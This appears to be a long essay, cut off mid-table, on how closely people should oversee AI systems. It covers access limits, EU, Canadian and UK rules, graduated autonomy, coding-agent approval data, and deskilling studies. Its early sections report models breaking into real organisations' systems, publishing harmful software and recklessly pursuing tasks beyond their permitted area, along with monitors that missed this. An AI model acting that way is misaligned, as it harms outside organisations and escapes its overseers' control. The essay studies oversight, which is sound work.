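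Before its security incidents, Anthropic already had test results for its models, because it regularly ran cybersecurity exercises on them before release. Those tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic explains that it had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted area. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

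Even the 30% is hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Results from simulations can't show whether these models would behave better in a real setting or wrongly conclude that it was simulated too and act the same way.

Limiting a system's access, unlike relying on its record, doesn't require anyone to predict what the system will do. If the wholesaler's AI can read invoices but can't instruct the bank, it can't make a payment however badly it behaves. But if the bookkeeper pays whatever the AI lists in its spreadsheet, the AI controls the money through her, and the firm should supervise it as if it had access to the bank.

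### Many small decisions

Some harms are too small to notice one at a time. Suppose a large retailer's AI decides 10 million refund claims a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them, at an average of $30 each. If checking a claim takes $5 of a person's time and catches 60% of the errors, each check saves an average of 18 cents, so checking every claim isn't worthwhile. Yet customers lose $3 million a year. A random sample of 2,000 claims would cost $10,000 to check and would contain about 20 wrong refusals. If these had a common cause, the retailer could fix it for everyone. The retailer can therefore reasonably let the AI decide most claims alone, as long as somebody is responsible for the total harm.

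Harm can also accumulate for one person. Suppose five firms each wrongly reject 20% of good job applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. A good applicant who applies to all five has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being rejected everywhere. If all five use the same AI with the same 20% error rate, and it makes the same decision about her each time, her chance is 1 in 5. A firm that reviews only its own decisions won't see the difference, because its own accuracy hasn't changed.

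The medallists warn that mass-producing true-or-false statements ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop, even though each computer-checked theorem is true and may be useful. If they are right, checking individual proofs would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to look at the field as a whole, for instance at whether students are still learning to prove things.

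### Harmless tasks with dangerous access

A trivial task can require access that could do serious harm. Mondaq's article describes agents in mailboxes as relatively benign, and agents interconnected with other companies' systems as more concerning. But an assistant that tidies the wholesaler's mailbox may also be able to send mail in the owner's name, including a message that tells a customer to pay into a different account. It might do this by mistake, or because an outsider has sent it misleading instructions. The owner thinks of the job as tidying, and so supervises the assistant too lightly for the access it has.

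A firm would do better to classify the system by the worst thing it could do with its access, and reduce that access to what the task needs. An assistant that can sort mail but can't send it is low-risk. Limiting access also makes the assistant less useful, and people tend to grant more access as they find more for it to do.

The exercises in Anthropic's incidents were also harmless as designed. Each asked a Claude model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, a standard way to measure hacking skill. The danger came from what the models could access and from what Anthropic calls recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

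### When the low-risk label is wrong

The same incidents show the risk of misclassifying a setting. Anthropic thought the tests were simulations, but because of a misunderstanding they were open to the real internet, according to TechSpot. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. Omitting them is reasonable in a sealed simulation, but here the mistake left the models with fewer protections when they could do real damage.

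Four models broke into real organisations' systems, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a real company's database. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed it to attack. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised this was false. Anthropic thinks the model may have stopped by luck, since it usually carried on when researchers re-ran it from earlier points in the record.

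In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It revised this view in September. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, but it had plenty of evidence that they were real. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

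The wrong label wasn't the only cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Still, Anthropic believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended.

An AI monitor can inherit a mistake from the model it watches. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the records of the incidents. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen worked reliably. But monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. They failed to provide an independent check, as do tests that an AI writes for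 its own work when they repeat its misreading.

A firm deciding whether to stop checking tasks it has labelled low-risk can account for the chance that a label is wrong. Suppose skipping a check saves $20, and a mislabelled task causes an average loss of $50,000 that a check would have prevented. The firm then loses money overall if more than one label in 2,500 is wrong. Few organisations know their error rate that precisely. Some labels, however, are easy to test. For example, before starting an exercise that is supposed to have no internet access, an engineer can try to connect to an outside address.

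### Decisions that may need a person however accurate the AI is

Under all these criteria, the purpose of oversight is to prevent mistakes. Some people think certain decisions need a human for other reasons, so even a perfect record would not justify leaving them to an AI. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* ("Participants in the meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life"), Pope Leo XIV (2026) told AI researchers in October that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that those about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" (English wording from Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*).

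One reason to have people make decisions is accountability. An AI can't lose its job or go to prison, and Leo XIV warns that giving AI systems legal personality would leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". This is a good reason to have somebody answer for every decision but a weaker reason to have somebody make it, because a government can hold the head of an agency responsible for a system she chose to deploy. A clerk who signs what the system has decided may even make accountability worse by becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

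Leo XIV also appeals to dignity. He says that when an authority enters a person in a list of suspects or a border-control database, it risks reducing that person to a piece of data. A human official can listen to someone explain why her case is unusual and recognise what the decision will mean to her, but only if the official has time. A tired clerk who decides a claim after 20 seconds with the file shows the claimant little of the respect that a human decision was supposed to provide.

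Of these reasons, legitimacy is the hardest to address by improving the AI. Even if a model could predict the result of every election with 99.9% accuracy, hardly anyone would accept its prediction in place of the vote, because voting is how citizens authorise a government. Some people think of jury trials in a similar way. But if an elected parliament passed a law letting an AI decide parking appeals, the AI's decisions would have some democratic authority.

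The main reply to this is that inaccurate human decisions also wrong people. Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to a disability benefit. If officials would wrongly refuse 8% of them and an AI 5%, requiring officials to decide would deny 300 more people money they are owed. It would be hard to justify this to them on the grounds that a human decision respects their dignity. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined several justifications for such a right, concluded that none supports it in general, and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

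One compromise is to let the AI decide first and give anyone it decides against a right to appeal to a person. In the benefits example, the AI would wrongly refuse 500 people. If 60% of them appealed, and officials corrected 70% of those refusals after hearing the claimants' evidence, 290 people would still be wrongly denied benefits, compared with 800 if officials had decided every case. The 200 who never appealed would probably include many of those least able to deal with a government office, so the agency would have to make appealing very easy.

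The reply from accuracy also assumes that decisions can be checked against a right answer. The question of whether a scan shows a tumour usually has one, as do most benefit claims. It is less clear that there is a right answer to how many years a burglar should spend in prison, or whether a court should show mercy to someone who stole for her children. An AI's "accuracy" on such questions can only mean how closely it agrees with some group of people, perhaps past judges, who may have been unjust. Evidence that people are less accurate than the AI therefore doesn't refute the case for having them decide these questions.

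## Lighter oversight in law and in practice

Lawmakers and companies have to decide how closely people should supervise an AI system before anyone knows what it will do in a particular case. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems that contribute little to a decision, and Canada's rules for government depend on how much harm the decision could do. Companies that run AI agents increasingly base supervision on past performance.

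### Exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies most of its duties, including human oversight under Article 14, only to high-risk systems. A system can count as high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as education, employment and the courts. Article 6(3), whose current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts those Annex III systems that pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of task, and the Act's preamble gives examples.

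| What the provider intends the AI to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sort incoming documents into categories |
| Improve the result of work a person has already completed | Make the wording of a finished letter more professional |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flag marks that don't fit a teacher's usual grading |
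| Prepare for an assessment | Translate documents that an official will read |

In all four cases, a person is still supposed to make the decision that matters, and none of the conditions concerns how often the AI is right.

But a person can only decide on what reaches her. The preamble also counts detecting duplicates among a large number of applications as a narrow procedural task. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications and the AI wrongly discards 1% of them as duplicates. No recruiter will see those 100 applications, however carefully she reads the rest.

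The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate traits such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A program that ranks job applicants by predicted performance is therefore high-risk, even if its provider describes the ranking as preparation for a recruiter's decision. Without this rule, providers could have used the fourth condition to exempt many of the systems that most affect people's lives.

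Article 6(3), which the law firm Freshfields calls a "filter mechanism", lets providers declare that their own systems are not high-risk. They must register the system in an EU database, write down their reasoning before putting the system on the market, and show the assessment to national authorities on request. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but the legislators kept it in a shorter form. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. No authority has to approve an exemption in advance, and a provider saves money if it finds that its own system is exempt.

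General-purpose agents are hard to classify under this scheme because the same agent could tidy a calendar or screen job applicants. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that classification depends partly on the provider's intended use, and that it was unclear whether providers could avoid the high-risk class by describing that use narrowly. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make this harder by counting a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

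Under the Act, the Commission may also add or modify conditions for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that this is needed to maintain protection. When deciding whether to add uses to Annex III, it must consider how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily people can reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. An organisation's own standard might be less strict, since an agency could pay a wrongly refused benefit a year late and regard the mistake as undone.

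Evidence about how providers use the exemption will take time to arrive. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for those embedded in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the first of the original dates. Legislators postponed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would apply them.

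### Canada's four levels and the UK's change of default

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades the decision rather than the AI's part in it. It applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score puts the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Role of people |
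|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

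A human must make the decision from Level III upward, however accurate the system is. The rule follows the reasoning that small, reversible harms justify lighter oversight, and it gives departments a clear threshold.

Level III starts just above 50% of the maximum impact score, but a department that reports enough safeguards, such as consultation and data quality checks, gets a 15% reduction. A system that scores 55% can therefore drop to Level II, where no person has to decide. The reduction is reasonable if the safeguards make serious errors rarer, but they don't make the remaining errors easier to reverse, and the department reports on its own safeguards.

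The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions for a wider range of organisations. UK data protection law used to prohibit decisions with legal or similarly significant effects based solely on automated processing, unless the person had explicitly consented, a contract required the decision or another law allowed it. The Act generally permits such decisions, but the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

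Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation can't avoid the safeguards by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. For most decisions, though, the law now relies on human review after the decision is made, and only if someone asks for it. People who don't know they can object will get no review, like the benefit claimants in the earlier example who never appeal. Challenges also give the organisation a biased sample of its errors. A lender will hear from people it wrongly refused but not from people to whom it wrongly lent money, so it still needs to check a random sample of its decisions.

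### Letting an AI earn its autonomy

Under all three laws, good performance alone doesn't change a system's legal category. Graduated autonomy means relaxing approval requirements step by step as a system proves reliable. A companion report in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adopts this as a principle for AI agents. Because agents take too many actions for people to approve each one, the report recommends human decisions at defined points, with the amount of oversight depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Under its approach, developers relax approval requirements only when data on an agent's performance support doing so.

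The wholesaler from earlier sections could apply this to the AI that pays its suppliers. At first the bookkeeper would approve every payment. Once enough had proved correct, the AI could pay known suppliers up to $500 without approval, and later up to $5,000. A payment to a new bank account would still need approval, because the firm might never recover money sent to a fraudster.

The performance data have to come from a better source than the reviewer's approvals. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. A reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful ones rejects 30 actions and approves 97% of the total. If she gets tired and catches only 10%, she rejects 5 and approves 99.5%. A firm that measured reliability by the approval rate would wrongly conclude that the agent had improved, and would relax oversight just when the reviewer had become less attentive.

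Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they respond when an AI agent asks for permission. How closely the practitioners checked a request depended on the task's risk and importance, but also on time pressure. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. A firm would do better to have someone who isn't in a hurry review a random sample of the agent's actions, including approved ones.

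The principle describes how an agent gains autonomy, but an organisation also needs to decide in advance when to tighten approval again. One reason would be a rising error rate in the random sample. Another would be a new model or task, even before any error appears, because the old record may no longer apply. A single severe action can also be enough. If the organisation gave an agent wide access because it estimated that the agent would destroy records less than once in a million actions, one such event in the first 10,000 is strong evidence that the estimate was wrong.

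Requiring more human approvals can make oversight worse. If a bookkeeper who approves an AI's payments begins to miss errors that her firm planted to test her, sending her more payments to approve will probably make her less attentive. The firm should instead lower the limit on what the AI can pay, or have the AI do less, until people can keep up.

Tightening oversight is also likely to be harder than relaxing it. By the time a problem appears, the firm may have given the bookkeeper other work and promised its suppliers faster payment. It would help to write down the conditions for returning to closer oversight while returning is still easy.

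### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening provides unusually good evidence on lighter oversight. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. From 2021 to 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening in which an AI first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test screening by AI alone.

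Lång and colleagues published interim results in 2023, covering about 80,000 of the women. The AI-supported group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the other group's 83,231. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, including "interval cancers", which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
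|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of false alarms was about the same in both groups. Interval cancers matter because they include cancers the radiologists missed and tend to be more aggressive. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was substantially worse than double reading, and on that question the result was reassuring. A trial would need more than a million women to show that a true 12% fall was not due to chance.

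The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is harder to interpret. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI's only effect had been to find those 11 cancers earlier, the share would have risen to about 77%. Most of the other 65 were presumably cancers that would have shown up at a later screening or never caused symptoms, although chance differences between the groups may also have contributed. Finding a dangerous cancer one screening earlier can save a life, but finding a harmless one raises the detection figure just as much and leads to unnecessary treatment.

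The trial also removed the second radiologist from most examinations and gave the remaining one the AI's help at the same time, so it doesn't show that the second reading had been unnecessary. The results support the procedure as a whole, with the AI system and radiologists used in the trial.

The researchers could measure the effect of lighter oversight because most of the relevant cancers become apparent within about two years, whether or not a radiologist noticed them. Doctors confirm these cancers by examining tissue, without relying on the AI or the original radiologists. Hospitals had also used double reading for years, which provided a comparison group, and they screen enough women that even a rare outcome occurred 175 times.

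Few other uses of AI have all these advantages. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done in the job. A flaw in a program may cause trouble years later, when nobody can tell whether a second reviewer would have caught it. Even 106,000 cases may not include a single rare disaster. Results can also arrive too late to be useful. The full mammography results appeared about three years after the last woman joined the trial, whereas AI companies now replace their leading models every few months. Software companies could at least randomly assign each change to either one reviewer or two and compare how many faults appear later.

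### How people approve a coding agent's actions

Coding agents provide the most data on how people relax their own oversight. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off manual approval completely in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

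Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned when their help is needed. The company concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer.

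The same figures are also compatible with complacency. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even these users interrupt Claude in only 9% of turns, and many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step herself. If the 32% share is the same for new and experienced users, interruptions to supply context or corrections rise with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%.

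Anthropic gives other possible reasons for the pattern. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start. The study reports the two trends separately, so it doesn't establish that the people who turn off approval also watch more closely.

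Agents built by Anthropic's business customers appear to have received less human oversight on complex tasks than on simple ones. The company estimated that people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. It regards these figures as upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Most of the actions were low-stakes, however, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

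A survey of 203 developers gives more support to the complacency reading. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked how carefully developers reviewed an agent's code and how often they approved its actions without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password while it works and leave no trace in the finished program. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

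Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with other precautions. These developers tended to review agents' requests less closely, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Developers on safety-critical systems reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those aware of none.

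An agent's autonomy also depended far more on the developer than on the work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the autonomy they granted, and differences between activities, such as testing, planning and security, for about 2%. This differs sharply from graduated autonomy, in which the risk of an action is supposed to determine the level of approval.

The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and it can't show what causes what. Approving without close review also isn't always careless, since a developer may be working in a sealed environment where the agent can do no damage. But the people building safety-critical systems weren't among the more careful participants, which suggests that experienced users hadn't simply moved their attention to where it mattered most.

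The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that 80 involved users who had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't tell the user what she was agreeing to. For example, it might show a routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script would do. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to let through several of the riskier types of action, perhaps because the comparison gave them something concrete to check.

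Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided on every action separately. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the participants who set them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when prompted.

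Anthropic also lets users have an AI classifier approve or block actions in their place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and over time stop paying close attention. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most of the requests may well be harmless. In tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted a dangerous action without the user's authorisation. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise let Claude act without asking for approval, and arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

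It isn't known how the classifier compares with an ordinary, somewhat tired user. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude actions nobody noticed. A company could run an experiment in which an agent occasionally attempts something its user hasn't authorised, with a hidden block to prevent damage, and count how often new users, experienced users and the classifier stop it in time. This would also test the competing interpretations of Anthropic's usage data. If experienced users who had turned off approval stopped as many of these attempts as beginners who approved each step, that would be good evidence that the experienced users were still supervising the agent.

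## Evidence that relying on AI weakens human skill

A user who has stopped approving an AI agent's actions can start again, but this will do little good if she can no longer tell which actions are harmful. Many researchers worry that using AI weakens this ability. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) even states that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence is more mixed, partly because people use "deskilling" to mean several different things.

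### Three things called deskilling

Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeper has used an AI to help check invoices for a year, and on a day when it is offline she finds surprisingly few of the wrong ones. She may have lost a skill she once had. If she joined the firm straight from school and has always worked with the AI, she may never have learned it. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls this "never-skilling". Or she may still have the skill but be in the habit of waiting for the AI to point out errors, in which case she would be back to normal after a week or two without it.

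The firm needs to know which possibility is true, because the remedies range from occasionally switching off the AI to training her from the beginning. Each possibility also calls for a different kind of study.

| What has happened | How a study could detect it |
|---|---|
| She has lost a skill | Test people without AI before they start using it and again well after they stop, and compare them with similar people who never used it |
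| She never acquired the skill | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it |
| She performs worse only while the tool is part of her job | Test people without AI before, during and after a period in which they use it regularly |

Records of how people use AI products can't replace these studies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure whether people are forming new skills, but only on a small scale.

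### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among doctors in only one study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres where doctors inspect patients' large bowels with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and as part of a trial they used it only on some days.

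The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, though its true size could be about 2 to 10 percentage points.

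These figures don't measure skill directly, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. If 40% of patients had an adenoma in both periods, the doctors went from finding one in 71% of those patients to finding one in 56%. But the results would be the same if the doctors' success rate stayed at 71% and the share of patients with adenomas fell from 40% to about 32%. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate these explanations, and the study had no centres that went without AI over the same months.

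Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways that weren't recorded. Even with AI, the doctors then found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below their original 28.4% without it. That gap could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another reading, that trials comparing AI with unaided doctors overstate the AI's benefit because the unaided doctors have already got worse.

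The fall was also uneven. For the five female endoscopists, the share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. For the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The centres with the highest initial rates fell the most, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per procedure didn't change, but these were rare enough that the study could have missed a modest fall.

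In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign interpretation, "skill reallocation", in which doctors with a reliable AI may spend less effort on spotting growths in each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about what they find. This is possible, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that reallocation is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors said the study generated a hypothesis and did not settle the question.

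Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They were still using the AI on other days, so they may have carried over a habit of waiting for its marks. To find out, researchers would have to take the AI away for longer.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth, such as an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

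| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may therefore have been an effect that disappears once the AI is gone.

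The trial provides only limited reassurance about experienced doctors. Its results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be a serious loss. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may have paid little attention to it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill to a tool they ignore. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning. An average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and they might have improved over that time if they had never used AI. If so, the absence of change would itself be a sign of never-skilling, but the trial can't show whether this happened because it had no comparison group.

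Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. One hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched procedures. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. Like the Polish doctors, these doctors regularly used AI during the same period, so a temporary effect doesn't explain why the results differ. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could have hidden some harm from AI.

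Trainees may even benefit from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues report that doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, so the AI-trained ones may just have been more talented. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a large and lasting loss of skill seem less likely than the Polish result alone did, but none randomly assigned doctors to years of work with or without AI.

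### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades, so they are a good group in which to study gradual loss of skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

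A pilot also needs these skills to supervise the automation. She can't tell that the autopilot is heading for the wrong place unless she knows where the aircraft is and where it should go next. The pilots who struggled with these tasks were often those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay engaged while supervising. But the causation could run the other way, since a pilot who finds it hard to follow the flight might be more inclined to think about something else.

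The study compared skills at one point in time and had no record of the same pilots' earlier performance, so it shows which skills were weak but only suggests that the pilots had lost them. Manual control can also weaken. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann found that long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. Budzyń and his co-authors cite the paper in their reply about the colonoscopy study.

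### Programmers learning a new library

The evidence that people fail to acquire skills is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people who are new to a task and test them the same day. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for making a program do several things at once. None had used Trio, but they weren't beginners at programming, and more than half had at least seven years' experience. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, was told to work as fast as possible, and then took a quiz without AI.

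In a study that Shen and Tamkin carried out at Anthropic, programmers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to the company's summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could easily be chance. Some programmers in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

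The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain an error, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read plenty of code, but the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. They hadn't specified this breakdown in advance, so it is exploratory.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

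| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
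| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

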